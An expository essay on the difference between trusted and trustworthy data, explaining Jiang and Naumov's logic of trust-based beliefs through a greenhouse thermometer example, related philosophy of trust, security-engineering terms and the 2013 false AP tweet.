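# Trusted and Trustworthy Data: Why a Plan an Agent Believes In Can Fail When Its Inputs Are False

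## Two properties of data: being trusted and being trustworthy

An agent trusts a piece of data when it reasons as if the data were right. The data are trustworthy when they reflect the world. Logicians, philosophers and computer security engineers distinguish these properties because data can have either one without the other. The difference matters most for plans. An agent can reason correctly from data it trusts and still make a plan that fails because the data are false.

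Suppose a grower has trays of tropical seedlings that the cold will kill. She carries them outside when the temperature is above 25°C and otherwise leaves them under glass. This morning the thermometer outside the window shows 30°C, so she carries them out. But the thermometer broke overnight, the morning is cold, and by noon the seedlings are dead. Her reasoning was correct, since the display does show 30, 30 is more than 25, and the rule about seedlings is sound. But she never considered whether the thermometer was working.

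An agent is anything that uses information to choose its actions, such as the grower, a firm, or a program that runs a heating system. A plan is a course of action for reaching a goal, and it may branch, as the grower's does. A data variable is a source of data whose value could have been different, such as the thermometer's reading, and a dataset is a set of such variables. A belief is whatever an agent takes to be true, whether or not it is. Knowledge must be true, and in the logics that deal with trusted data, the agent's data must also rule out every alternative. The grower knows that the display shows 30, but she only believes that it is hot outside.

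### Trust in people and trust in things

The distinction between trusting and deserving trust began with people. McLeod (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, treats trust as an attitude one person has towards another, and trustworthiness as a property of that other person. Either can change without the other. For McLeod, trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the trusted person really is trustworthy. If a thermometer was right every day for ten years and failed last night, trusting it this morning is justified but not well-grounded, so the grower who trusted it need not have been careless.

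A trustworthy person needs competence and some willingness to do the thing in question, but philosophers disagree about where the willingness has to come from. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin located it in self-interest. He argued that trustworthy people want the relationship to continue, so they treat the other party's interests as part of their own. McLeod objects with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to have them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

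This is a serious objection to a theory of trust between people, but most of it doesn't apply to thermometers, which have no motives. A thermometer's trustworthiness is only a matter of competence, or reliability, which Hardin's critics think is not enough in people. Hardin's point that trust usually has three parts, in which A trusts B to do X, does apply to thermometers. The grower trusts the thermometer for the temperature outside the window, but she would be unwise to trust it for the temperature at the far end of the field.

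Many philosophers would deny that anyone can trust a thermometer. Annette Baier's test for trust was the possibility of betrayal. The owner of a broken alarm clock may be disappointed but has not been betrayed, so the owner merely relied on the clock. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, replies that climbers speak of trusting a rope, and that people feel something much sharper than disappointment when the ground gives way under them. For Nguyen, to trust a thing is to rely on it and stop asking whether it will hold. Someone who tests each step while crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, also holds that people trust inanimate objects. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic trust in the senses and the environment, as well as in people, that must be in place before anyone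 can form justified beliefs.

Studying trusted data doesn't require settling this dispute, because a weaker notion, reliance, is enough. Richard Holton, whom McLeod cites, describes reliance as planning around the supposition that something will happen, which a person can do while doubting that it will. A grower who doubts the reading but carries her seedlings out anyway has trusted it in this sense, and what happens to the seedlings doesn't depend on whether she would feel betrayed if it were wrong.

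In *A logic of trust-based beliefs*, the logicians Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov (2024) apply the distinction to data. They quote McLeod's definitions and replace the trusted person with data variables. An agent may trust a dataset whether or not it is trustworthy, and may form beliefs based on that trust. Those beliefs are true if the dataset is trustworthy, but might be false if it is not. Jiang and Naumov use only as much of the notion of trust as they need to define such beliefs, and do not offer a general theory of it.

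Jiang and Naumov also start with trust and derive beliefs from it, which reverses an older explanation. In 1998, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone proposed that trust is built out of beliefs, so that trusting a plumber to turn up more or less means believing that the plumber will. Jiang and Naumov instead treat trust as a setting that the agent brings to the data, so one can work out what follows from trusting a thermometer without first explaining why anyone would.

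### "Trusted" in computer security

Computer security engineers also distinguish "trusted" from "trustworthy", and they use "trusted" more as a warning than as praise. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, adopts a definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA): a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that will not fail. In Anderson's example, an NSA employee is seen in an airport toilet stall selling key material to a Chinese diplomat. Assuming nobody authorised the sale, the employee is "trusted but not trustworthy".

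This definition doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. The employee counts as trusted because of the damage he could do, even if his superiors have doubted him for years. By the same standard, the thermometer is trusted because the seedlings die if it is wrong. A designer should therefore want fewer trusted parts. A developer of microkernels (operating systems cut down to a minimal core) makes this case in microkerneldude's blog post *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (2008). The post puts the security-critical code of one such system at as little as 20,000 lines and argues that so little code will contain fewer faults.

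The field does not use these terms consistently, though. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, defines a trusted computer system as one with enough hardware and software safeguards to justify using it for information at several levels of secrecy at once. Here a system has to earn the label "trusted", which makes the word closer to Anderson's "trustworthy". The same glossary defines the trusted computing base as all the mechanisms that enforce the security policy. According to that entry, correct enforcement depends both on these mechanisms and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as each user's clearance. This is the same problem the grower has. If an administrator enters the wrong clearance, a flawless mechanism can give the wrong person access to secret files, and inspecting the mechanism will not reveal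 a fault.

More recent guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is closer to the philosophers on the meaning of trust. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) treats trust as a belief, which people may hold about a system whether or not the system deserves it. But it requires trustworthiness to be demonstrated by evidence, so an accurate thermometer that nobody has tested is not yet trustworthy. Jiang and Naumov would count that thermometer as trustworthy, because they treat trustworthiness as a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone has shown. Anderson's "will not fail" differs from both because it also covers the future. The factual sense is the useful one for explaining why a plan failed, since cold air kills seedlings whether or not the thermometer has been certified.

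### Four worlds and one thermometer

Jiang and Naumov use possible worlds to make the factual sense precise. A possible world is one complete way things could be, including the weather and the state of the thermometer. In their example, "hot" means above 25°C and "cold" means 25°C or below. They pick out four worlds, and the last column of the table shows the result of applying the grower's rule to each.

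| World | Weather | Thermometer | Reading | What happens if the grower trusts the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | hot | working | 30°C | seedlings go out and live |
| w2 | cold | broken | 30°C | seedlings go out and die |
| w3 | hot | broken | 30°C | seedlings go out and live |
| w4 | cold | working | 20°C | seedlings stay in and live |

Other worlds are possible, such as one in which it is hot and a broken thermometer shows 20, but these four are enough here.

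Two worlds are indistinguishable by a data variable if the variable has the same value in both. The thermometer reads 30 in w1, w2 and w3 and 20 in w4, so someone who has only the thermometer cannot tell the first three worlds apart. Indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, so it divides the worlds into groups, here {w1, w2, w3} and {w4}, with each world in exactly one group. The formal definition uses the groups rather than the readings, because what an agent can rule out depends only on whether worlds agree on the reading. With several variables, two worlds are indistinguishable only if they agree on every one. For example, if the grower also put a hand out of the window, they could tell w2 from w1 and w3.

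So far the model contains only the data. A trustworthiness model, as Jiang and Naumov define it, also lists which data variables are trustworthy in each world. The thermometer is on the list in w1 and w4, and the list is empty in w2 and w3. The grower can read the temperature on the display but can't tell from it whether the thermometer is trustworthy.

An agent who trusts the thermometer disregards every world in which the thermometer is not trustworthy, which rules out w2 and w3. The reading of 30 rules out w4. Only w1 remains, and it is hot in w1, so the agent concludes that it is hot. Jiang and Naumov's formal belief operator generalises this step. Now suppose that the actual world is w2. The agent reasons in the same way and so rules out the actual world. Even if every later inference is correct, its plan will be for w1 rather than w2.

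### A correct reading and a working instrument

World w3 is the awkward case because the thermometer is broken but happens to show 30 when it is hot. Jiang and Naumov mention the saying that a broken clock is right twice a day. A grower who trusts the thermometer in w3 ends up with a true belief and live seedlings. Is the thermometer trustworthy there?

In the 2024 paper, the thermometer is untrustworthy in w3 because it is trustworthy only in the worlds where it is not broken. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) explains the term differently. In that paper, a variable is trustworthy in a given world if it matches how things are there. The thermometer's reading matches the weather in w3, so the thermometer is trustworthy in w3 under the later explanation.

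The example in the 2025 paper does not show the conflict. It concerns a message that hackers sent from the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account on 23 April 2013, reporting two explosions in the White House and an injury to President Obama. The model has three worlds. In the first, the White House is safe and the AP tweets about a wedding. In the second, which is the actual world, the White House is safe but the tweet reports explosions. In the third, the explosions are real and the tweet is correct. The model has no counterpart to w3, which would be a world where hackers invent a report of explosions and explosions happen to occur. The formal definitions do not resolve the conflict either. Both papers assign each world a set of trustworthy variables, but neither makes membership in that set depend on the condition of the source or the correctness of its value, so whoever builds the model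 decides which variables belong.

It is better to require both that the source is working and that its value fits the world. This requirement agrees with the verdict on every world in both examples. The choice doesn't affect the conclusion that it is hot, because it is hot in both w1 and w3, but it does affect other beliefs. For an agent who trusts the thermometer to conclude that it works, trust must remove w3 as well as w2.

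It also matters to any plan that relies on more than one thermometer reading. Suppose the grower plans to bring the seedlings back in when the reading falls to 25. In w1 this works. In w3, if the display has stuck at 30, the evening air cools but the reading doesn't change, and the seedlings spend the night outside. The noon reading was correct, but it would have been 30 in any weather. Most plans depend on the reading changing with the temperature, as it does on a working thermometer. It is an old question in epistemology whether a grower in w3 knew at noon that it was hot, since the reading was correct by luck.

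### What each combination costs

The agent controls whether it trusts the data. Whether the data are trustworthy is, at the moment of decision, out of its hands.

When an agent trusts trustworthy data, as in w1, the data cause no loss, though the plan may still fail for an unrelated reason, such as slugs. Trust of this kind also saves effort, which is a large part of its appeal. Nguyen argues that beings with limited minds must often stop questioning what they rely on in order to cope, and a grower who trusts a good thermometer saves herself a walk outside every morning.

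Trusting data that are not trustworthy is the harmful combination. The grower gets no warning of her loss in w2, because the display looks the same as it does in w1. The false AP tweet is an example in which the loss was measured. Two minutes after it appeared, the S&P 500 share index had fallen 0.95%, which Jiang and colleagues report wiped out $136.5 billion in value. Joseph Greco, a trader, blamed programs that monitor news sites and trade by fixed rules. World w3 is another case of this combination, because the grower has the same exposure as in w2, although she loses nothing on the first day.

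The harm in distrusting a good thermometer is easy to overlook because no seedlings die. A grower in w1 who refuses to assume that the thermometer works cannot rule out w2, and can be sure only that the display shows 30. So she leaves the seedlings inside and they miss a day of sun, or she goes out to check. This is a minor inconvenience with one thermometer, but an agent that relies on thousands of readings an hour could not ignore or check each of them.

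A grower who distrusts a broken thermometer is about as well off as one who has no thermometer. But she can't tell whether hers is broken, because w1 and w2 look the same to her whether or not she trusts it. She therefore has to choose between two policies, each of which does well in one of those worlds and badly in the other. NIST advises anyone deciding whether to trust a system to consider what will happen if it doesn't perform as expected. For the grower, that means comparing a lost day of sun with a tray of dead seedlings, and asking how often thermometers break.

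The grower cannot see which world she is in, and there are four main views of what her plan may rest on. Jiang and Naumov (2023), in *The Logic of Doxastic Strategies*, let it rest on belief conditional on trust, so the plan is sure to work if the data she trusts are also trustworthy, but has no such guarantee if they are not. A stricter view requires knowledge, so she may carry the seedlings out only if her information shows that this will go well, without any assumption about the thermometer. A third view judges the choice by her beliefs, so she acted correctly if carrying the seedlings out was right given what she believed, even if they died. The fourth replaces the yes or no of trust with a degree of confidence, so a thermometer that is right on 95 days in 100 may be good enough for a tray of seedlings but not nearly good enough for something irreplaceable.

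## Belief as knowledge that depends on trust

Jiang and Naumov allow a plan to be based on belief, which they treat as conditional knowledge. An agent believes from its data whatever it would know if the data it trusts were trustworthy. The grower believes it is hot because she would know it was hot if her thermometer were working.

Knowing which data somebody has and which data they trust is enough here to say what they believe, whereas normally one would have to know something about their mind.

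### The definition

Jiang and Naumov write $B_X^T\,p$ for "if the agent trusts dataset $T$, then dataset $X$ informs the belief that $p$". $X$ holds the variables whose values the agent has, and $T$ holds the variables it trusts. The formula is true in a world $w$ when $p$ is true in every world $u$ that meets two conditions:

1. $u$ agrees with $w$ on the value of every variable in $X$, and
2. every variable in $T$ is trustworthy in $u$.

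The formula describes what the data support for any agent who has $X$ and trusts $T$, including conclusions that no actual person would draw. Logicians call this idealisation logical omniscience, and Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, counts it among the main problems of the field. A security analyst, for instance, can't use such a logic to describe an attacker who is unable to factor a large number, because it assumes that everyone knows all the consequences of what they know. The idealisation does little harm in the grower's problem. It excludes bad reasoning, so any false belief must come from the data.

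If $T$ is empty, the second condition excludes nothing, so $p$ must be true in every world that agrees with the actual one on $X$. This is data-informed knowledge, often written $K_X\,p$. Knowledge is therefore the special case of this kind of belief in which the agent trusts nothing.

The definition also yields the guarantee that the view depends on. If $B_X^T\,p$ is true in $w$ and every variable in $T$ is trustworthy in $w$, then $p$ is true in $w$. This is because $w$ agrees with itself on $X$ and so, given that the variables in $T$ are trustworthy, is one of the worlds $u$ in the definition.

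The proof doesn't work for a world where some variable in $T$ is untrustworthy, because that world fails the second condition. In such a world, $p$ may be false or true by luck.

### Two thermometers

The difference between having data and trusting it is clearer with a second instrument. Jiang and Naumov describe two thermometers, either or both of which may be broken, and pick out four worlds. The weather below follows from whichever thermometer is working, and the readings in u4 are illustrative.

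| World | Weather | First thermometer ($t_1$) | Second thermometer ($t_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | hot | working, shows 30°C | working, shows 30°C |
| u2 | cold | broken, shows 30°C | working, shows 20°C |
| u3 | hot | working, shows 30°C | broken, shows 20°C |
| u4 | cold | working, shows 20°C | working, shows 20°C |

Suppose that the actual world is u1 and the grower trusts both thermometers but can see only the first. It shows 30, which rules out u4. Her trust in both rules out u2 and u3, where one of them is broken. Only u1 is left, and there the second thermometer shows 30 as well. So she believes that the second thermometer shows more than 25 without having looked at it:

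$$B_{t_1}^{t_1,t_2}(t_2 > 25)$$

She needs to trust both thermometers to reach the conclusion. If she stops trusting the first, u2 becomes possible again, and if she stops trusting the second, u3 does. In both cases, the second thermometer shows 20. Trusting the first thermometer lets her infer the weather from its reading, and trusting the second lets her infer its reading from the weather.

Trusting both thermometers is enough for her to believe that $t_1 = t_2$ before she looks at anything, because they agree in every world where both work. Here $X$ is empty, so the belief comes from trust alone.

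In u2 and u3, she also believes that the second thermometer shows more than 25, because the first thermometer shows 30 there too, but the belief is false in both worlds. In u3 it is hot and the thermometer she is looking at works, but her belief is false because she also trusted an instrument she couldn't see. The guarantee applies to $T$ as a whole, so each variable she adds to $T$ gives her more beliefs and one more way for them to be false.

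Trust in this sense is trust in the instrument, whatever it shows. Jiang and Naumov contrast it with the case of someone who knows that a thermometer is broken but sees that it shows 30, the same as a phone they trust. That person trusts the value but not the thermometer. Jiang and Naumov call this *de re* trust, as opposed to the *de dicto* trust of their own logic, and remark that it seems to result from beliefs rather than produce them. Their models don't cover *de re* trust.

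### Using data without trusting them

An agent can also learn from data that it doesn't trust. Jiang and Naumov's *In Data We Trust* (2022), which presents the first version of the logic, uses the example of a start-up waiting for a regulator's decision on its only drug. The day before the announcement, *The Post* predicts approval and *The Times* predicts rejection. An investor who reads *The Post* and trusts it believes that the drug will be approved. That belief alone is no reason to buy shares, because the price has already risen if everyone expects approval.

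Now suppose it is well known that many investors trust *The Times*. Someone who reads both papers but trusts only *The Post* can work out that those investors expect a rejection and that the shares are therefore cheap. This person believes it is a good time to buy. That belief depends on an article in *The Times* whose prediction they think is wrong, so *The Times* belongs in $X$ but not in $T$.

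Older conditional belief operators, such as "the agent believes $p$, given $q$", can express the simple thermometer case by taking $q$ to be "the thermometer is not broken". Jiang and Naumov argue that their operator improves on these because it separates what the agent has read from what it trusts. The investor example shows why this separation is useful.

### The axioms

The logic has a short list of axioms, and four of them do most of the work. By the Truth axiom, whatever data inform without any trust is true:

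$$B_X^{\varnothing}\,p \to p$$

No such axiom holds for a non-empty $T$, since the grower's belief that it is hot can be false. What does hold is the Trust axiom:

$$B_X^T(B_Y^T\,p \to p)$$

Anyone who trusts $T$ believes that every belief based on trust in $T$ is true. $X$ and $Y$ can be unrelated, and $X$ may be empty. So the grower believes, before she looks at any display, that whatever people come to believe based on trust in her thermometer will be true. As long as she trusts it, she can't regard any particular belief drawn from it as an error.

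The Negative Introspection axiom concerns what an agent can tell about its own position:

$$\neg B_X^T\,p \to B_X^{\varnothing}\,\neg B_X^T\,p$$

If an agent's data don't support a belief, the agent can know this from the data alone. The data determine which worlds the agent can't tell apart, and all of those worlds support the same beliefs. Jiang and Naumov also prove that an agent can know which beliefs its data and trust do support.

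Aucher reports that most philosophers reject negative introspection for knowledge. In his example, a professor is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday, but it is on Tuesday, so she doesn't know that it is on Thursday. Negative introspection would require her to know that she doesn't know this, which is absurd if she is certain of it.

The objection is sound against an axiom about conviction, but data-informed knowledge is different from conviction. The grower's display shows 30 both in worlds where it is hot and in worlds where it is cold, so the reading alone can't establish that it is hot, and anyone who has the reading can work that out. In this logic, the grower believes that it is hot and also knows that she doesn't know it. Few people who glance at a thermometer think like that, but the formula describes what an outside observer could derive from her data and is a poor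 guide to how sure she feels.

This detachment keeps belief from turning into knowledge. Aucher sets out four principles that are plausible separately: beliefs are consistent, an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't, whatever it knows it believes, and whatever it believes it believes that it knows. Together they rule out false beliefs. If an agent believes something, then by the last principle it also believes that it knows it. If it didn't know it, it would know that it didn't, and would therefore believe that it didn't, which would make its beliefs inconsistent. So it must know it. Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that dropping any one of these principles blocks the argument. The last principle fails in the logic of trust-based beliefs, since the grower doesn't believe that she knows. Consistency also fails when trusted data conflict.

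The Monotonicity axiom is the most restrictive of the four. If $X'$ includes $X$ and $T'$ includes $T$, then

$$B_X^T\,p \to B_{X'}^{T'}\,p$$

In this logic, an agent never loses a belief by gaining data or trust, at least when the belief is about a plain fact such as the weather. More data or trust can only shrink the set of worlds the agent has to consider, and what was true in all of them is true in all that remain. People often drop a belief when they learn something new, but the agent can drop a belief of this kind only by taking something out of $T$.

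The 2024 version of the logic adds a second form of this axiom. If the values of $X$ fix the values of $Y$, then $X$ informs every belief that $Y$ informs. This fails if $X$ fixes $Y$ only for someone who trusts $T$. Jiang and Naumov show this with an abstract model, and world u2 above is another example. A grower there who trusts both thermometers and sees 30 on the first believes she knows that the second also reads 30. In fact it reads 20. She believes that it is hot, while somebody with the same trust who looked only at the second thermometer would believe that it is cold.

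### What the proofs establish

Jiang and Naumov prove that their axioms are sound and complete. Soundness means that everything provable from the axioms is true in every world of every trustworthiness model. Completeness, which is harder to prove, means that if a statement doesn't follow from some assumptions by the axioms, some model has a world where the assumptions are true and the statement is false. So the statements provable from the axioms are exactly those that the definition makes true in every world of every model.

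The usual way to prove completeness is to build worlds from sets of formulas. The problem here is that two such worlds may match on everything that each of two variables informs alone but differ on what the two inform together. Jiang and Naumov avoid this with a method that Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi published in 1992. They arrange the worlds in a tree and label each branch with data variables. Two worlds are then indistinguishable by a variable if every branch on the only path between them is labelled with that variable.

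Neither theorem bears on whether the definition matches what people mean by "belief". If a logician applies the system to a real greenhouse but leaves out the possible world where the thermometer broke overnight, the conclusions about the weather may be wrong even though the proofs are still valid.

### Belief as knowledge under an assumption

The definition can be rearranged. It requires $p$ to be true in every world that agrees on $X$ and in which $T$ is trustworthy. That is the same as requiring "if $T$ is trustworthy, then $p$" to be true in every world that agrees on $X$. So

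$$B_X^T\,p \quad\text{amounts to}\quad K_X(T\text{ is trustworthy} \to p)$$

though one has to add a sentence for "$T$ is trustworthy" to Jiang and Naumov's language before one can write the right-hand side in it.

This pattern is much older than their work. Shoham and Moses (1989) proposed it in a conference paper, *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, and Moses and Shoham (1993) published a journal article under the same title. They proposed that belief is knowledge relative to an assumption, reversing the old view that knowledge is justified, true belief. According to *Communication Modalities* (2024), Moses had earlier used the pattern for agents that may be faulty, with the agent's own correctness as the assumption.

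Aucher sets out Moses and Shoham's three definitions of belief. They differ only in what an agent believes once it knows that its assumption $\alpha$ is false.

| "The agent believes $p$, assuming $\alpha$" means | What it believes once it knows that $\alpha$ is false |
|---|---|
| it knows that if $\alpha$ then $p$ | everything |
| it knows that if $\alpha$ then $p$; and if it knows that $\alpha$ is false, it also knows $p$ | only what it knows |
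| it knows that if $\alpha$ then $p$, and it doesn't know that $\alpha$ is false | nothing |

Jiang and Naumov's operator uses the definition in the top row. The grower with one thermometer would believe the same things under all three definitions, because nothing on her display shows that the thermometer is broken.

Aucher objects that all three definitions make belief the same as knowledge when $\alpha$ is trivially true, because "if $\alpha$ then $p$" is then just $p$. This objection is fatal if plain belief means belief under a trivial assumption, since people have many plain beliefs that are false. But Jiang and Naumov need not be read that way. The grower's plain belief about the weather already depends on the substantial assumption that her thermometer works. Someone who assumed nothing would believe only what their data prove, which seems to be all they should believe.

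This account can represent a false belief only as the product of misplaced trust, so it cannot represent one that comes from wishful thinking or a slip in arithmetic. It also leaves out where the assumption came from. Friedman and Halpern (1997), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, read Moses and Shoham as concerned with what follows from an assumption and not with how the agent arrived at it. The same is true of $T$, so the logic treats a grower who tested her thermometer every week the same as one who found hers in a skip.

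### When trusted data conflict

Suppose the grower looks at both thermometers in the greenhouse, and the first shows 30 while the second shows 20. She trusts both, but they cannot both be trustworthy in any world with these readings. Under the definition, she believes $p$ if $p$ is true in every world that meets the two conditions. No world meets them here, so she believes every $p$, including that it is hot, that it is cold, and that any unrelated claim is true.

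Logicians write this as $B_X^T\,\bot$, where $\bot$ stands for a contradiction. It is a bad state for anyone who has to act, since her beliefs now support carrying the seedlings out as strongly as leaving them in. But in every world with these readings, at least one of the thermometers is untrustworthy, so she now knows, without having to trust any of them, that one is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues write that in this situation the trusted set has to change. They regard the procedure for changing it as important but outside the scope of their work, since they aimed to separate what an agent should trust from what it should believe given its trust. The separation is reasonable and makes the logic much simpler, but the logic does not help the grower when she most needs it. If she drops the first thermometer from $T$, only world u2 remains and she believes that it is cold. If she drops the second,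 only u3 remains and she believes that it is hot. Nothing in the model favours either choice, so she would need something from outside it, such as a third thermometer or a record of how often each one has failed.

Moses and Shoham's other definitions would stop her from believing everything. Under the one in the bottom row of the table, she would believe nothing, not even that the first display shows 30, which she can see. The middle definition is better because she would still believe what she knows, namely the two readings and the fact that one of them is wrong. But under that definition, a grower with ten thermometers, nine showing 20 and one showing 30, would have to give up her belief about the weather altogether, when the sensible course is to ignore the odd one out.

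### A false tweet becomes public

In the greenhouse example, the data are already on display. But data often reach many agents at once, and what matters then is how their beliefs change. Jiang and colleagues extended the logic to this case in November 2025, using the example of the false Associated Press (AP) tweet that sent share prices down in April 2013.

The three worlds in their model can be called the wedding world, the hoax world (the actual one), and the attack world (where the explosions are real). The tweet is the data variable $t$, which is untrustworthy only in the hoax world.

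Before the tweet appears, an agent with only public information can't tell the three worlds apart. If it trusts the AP, it disregards the hoax world. That leaves the wedding world and the attack world, so it has no belief either way about an attack. Once the tweet is public, the agent also rules out the wedding world. Only the attack world remains, so the agent believes that the US economy is about to decline. Its trust hasn't changed, and its reasoning is correct both before and after the tweet.

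Jiang and colleagues write $[Y]\,p$ for "$p$ is true once the values of dataset $Y$ are public". The traders' position is then

$$[t]\,B_{\varnothing}^{t}(\text{the economy is about to decline})$$

The subscript is empty because public data need no further source. The hackers, who had seen the tweet before anyone else, could know that this formula was true. They only needed to know what the tweet would contain and that other people trusted the AP, and didn't have to trust the tweet themselves. An ordinary follower of the AP couldn't have predicted the same thing about their own beliefs, because as far as they knew, the next tweet could be about a wedding.

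Earlier logics of public announcement allow only true statements to be announced, so they can't treat the false AP tweet as an announcement. Jiang and colleagues instead announce the value of a variable. The announcement is accurate as a report of the tweet because the AP account did publish those words, even though the tweet is false.

What connects beliefs with announcements is the Commutativity axiom:

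$$[Y]\,B_X^T\,p \leftrightarrow B_{X\cup Y}^{T}\,[Y]\,p$$

The left side is what $X$ will support after $Y$ becomes public. The right side is what $X$ and $Y$ together support now about how things will be after $Y$ becomes public. The two sides agree because each holds exactly when $p$ is true, once $Y$ is public, in every world that matches the actual world on $X$, $Y$ and anything already public and where $T$ is trustworthy. So publication gives more agents access to the data without changing what the data support. For example, before 1:07 that afternoon, the hackers could have privately worked out everything that the AP's followers would soon believe.

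Jiang and colleagues show that an announcement can reverse a belief, but their examples are beliefs about announcements or about what other data reveal. Suppose that a memo settles some question and a spreadsheet doesn't. Somebody who has read the memo knows that the spreadsheet alone won't give anyone the answer. Once the memo is public, anyone with the spreadsheet also has the memo and therefore the answer, so the earlier belief, which was true when it was formed, is now false.

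An announcement can't, however, remove a plain belief about the world, by the same reasoning as for Monotonicity. If the AP publishes a second message saying that hackers sent the first, a trader who trusts both messages is left with no world in which both are trustworthy. The trader then believes everything, rather than just going back to believing that the White House is safe. To recover, the trader has to stop trusting the first message, but the logic has no rule for withdrawing trust.

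Jiang and colleagues also give an algorithm for model checking, which determines whether a given formula is true in a given world of a finite model. The obvious method fills in a table with an entry for every combination of a world, a part of the formula and a set of variables that might be public. With 30 variables there are over a billion such sets. Their algorithm first lists, for each part of the formula, the one set of public variables under which that part will matter. This list is no longer than the formula, and the table then needs only an entry for each world and each item on the list. The running time is polynomial, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of variables. This makes it practical to work out what a trusting agent in a large model would believe after an announcement, provided that someone has already written down the worlds and marked where each source is trustworthy.

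The model of the tweet fits what happened, but it doesn't test the explanation. Jiang and colleagues built it twelve years after the event, and the claim that automated trading caused the fall is based on one trader's opinion. They do show that a single false message can mislead everyone who trusts its source, even when no agent reasons badly.

### Trust that comes from beliefs or from proof

Jiang and Naumov name two other logical systems as the closest to their own. Churn-Jung Liau published the first in 2003. It has separate operators for belief, for acquiring information from another agent, and for trusting that agent's judgement on a particular statement, so one can trust a doctor about a rash but not about the stock market. Jiang and Naumov's $T$ is coarser, since a variable is either in it or not. A grower who trusts her thermometer in summer but not in frost would have to treat it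 as two variables.

The second system, by Perrotin, Galimullin, Canu and Alechina (2019), defines trust in terms of beliefs, the reverse of Jiang and Naumov's approach. Each agent uses its beliefs to update the set of agents it trusts as other agents make announcements. The only axiom linking trust and belief is that if $a$ trusts $b$, and $a$ believes that $b$ believes $p$, then $a$ believes $p$. Jiang and Naumov can prove a counterpart, $B_X^T B_Y^T\,p \to B_X^T\,p$. The Trust axiom gives the belief that $B_Y^T\,p$ implies $p$, and since beliefs are closed under inference, anyone who believes $B_Y^T\,p$ also believes $p$.

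Trust can change in the 2019 system, so it addresses how an agent comes to stop trusting a source, which Jiang and Naumov leave out. However, its agents can announce only beliefs from a restricted language, and Jiang and colleagues point out that its axioms come without a completeness proof. The system also deals with trust between agents and has no data variables, so a thermometer would have to be modeled as an agent with beliefs about the weather.

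A more basic disagreement is whether trust needs grounds. Genco (2024), in *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust*, analyses trust in a program as knowledge that a justification exists for relying on it. He makes trust depend on how the program is presented, so that someone can trust a program from the official website but distrust a pirated copy with identical code.

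Pezlar (2026), in *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge*, takes a stricter view, in which trust has to begin with someone witnessing a verification, such as a proof or a successful test. He gives trust its own operator, written here as $\mathsf{T}p$ for "$p$ is trusted". One may infer $\mathsf{T}p$ from a verification of $p$. If $p$ is trusted, and a verification of $p$ would make $q$ trusted, then $q$ is trusted too. But one can't infer $p$ from $\mathsf{T}p$, because people who trust a program seldom have the original proof at hand, and the program may still fail.

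To allow for failure, Pezlar defines $\mathsf{T}p$ as "$p$ or a failure" and adds a rule for supplying a fallback result when the failure occurs. He has to give up an attractive axiom, that nobody trusts a contradiction. A contradiction can't be true, so on his definition trusting one amounts to a failure, and the axiom would make failure impossible. Trust would then be the same as verification. Jiang and Naumov have a similar reason to allow $B_X^T\,\bot$. An axiom ruling it out would require every possible body of data to be compatible with the trustworthiness of $T$, so no evidence could show that a trusted source was bad.

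Pezlar rightly remarks that Jiang and Naumov treat trust "essentially just as a parameter of the belief modality". Their logic places no restriction on $T$, so an agent may trust an untested thermometer or a pair of dice. Pezlar says more about when trust is reasonable.

The parameter is more useful, however, for a plan that fails because its inputs are false. It lets one hold the data fixed and ask what the grower would believe if she trusted the first thermometer, the second, or neither. Pezlar expressly sets aside failures caused by hardware or faulty input, and the grower's thermometer is a case of both. She could hand the decision to a small program that opens the greenhouse doors when the thermometer reads above 25°C. If somebody verified that program completely, then by Pezlar's rules she could trust it to do what its specification requires. But on the morning after the thermometer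 broke, the program would still read 30°C and open the doors.

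## Plans believed to work, and the exact form of their guarantee

The grower's choice should depend on both her belief that it is hot and what each of her actions would lead to. In *The Logic of Doxastic Strategies*, Jiang and Naumov extended their logic from beliefs to plans. A doxastic (belief-related) strategy is a course of action that an agent believes, based on data it trusts, will reach its goal. Its guarantee has more conditions than the one for beliefs, partly because data can become unreliable while an action is under way.

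### Knowing that a plan exists and knowing which one it is

Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, describe a traveller at a fork in a road. She has read on a sign that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but she doesn't know which is which. In one possible state the left road is the good one, and in another the right road is. She knows that in either state some choice would bring her to prosperity, but this doesn't help her choose, because the good choice differs between the two states and she can't tell them apart.

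Now suppose that the left road leads to prosperity in both states. The traveller still can't tell which state she is in, but she can go left in either case. Naumov and Tao say that she now knows how to reach prosperity. Know-how requires a single action that works in every state the agent can't rule out, not just a possibly different action that works in each.

An agent can also have a winning choice without knowing it. If both roads led to death in the second state, a traveller in the first state could still reach prosperity by going left, but she could not rule out being in the second state.

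Similarly, a grower with no thermometer knows that she should either carry the seedlings out or leave them in, but she doesn't know which. She can use a thermometer to decide only if she trusts it.

### The definition

Jiang and Naumov call their models games, though a game may have only one player. A game has states, which serve as possible worlds, and each state has its own list of trustworthy data variables. A game also has actors, who choose actions, and a mechanism, which lists the possible moves. Each move consists of a state, an action for every actor, and a state that can come next. The same actions in the same state may lead to several different states, as when a gust of wind may or may not knock over a tray. They may also lead to none, in which case the game ends.

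Jiang and Naumov write "actor" instead of "agent" because the actors in a game have no data of their own. Anyone with the data can work out a plan, and somebody else can carry it out. For example, the grower can read the thermometer and send an assistant to move the trays.

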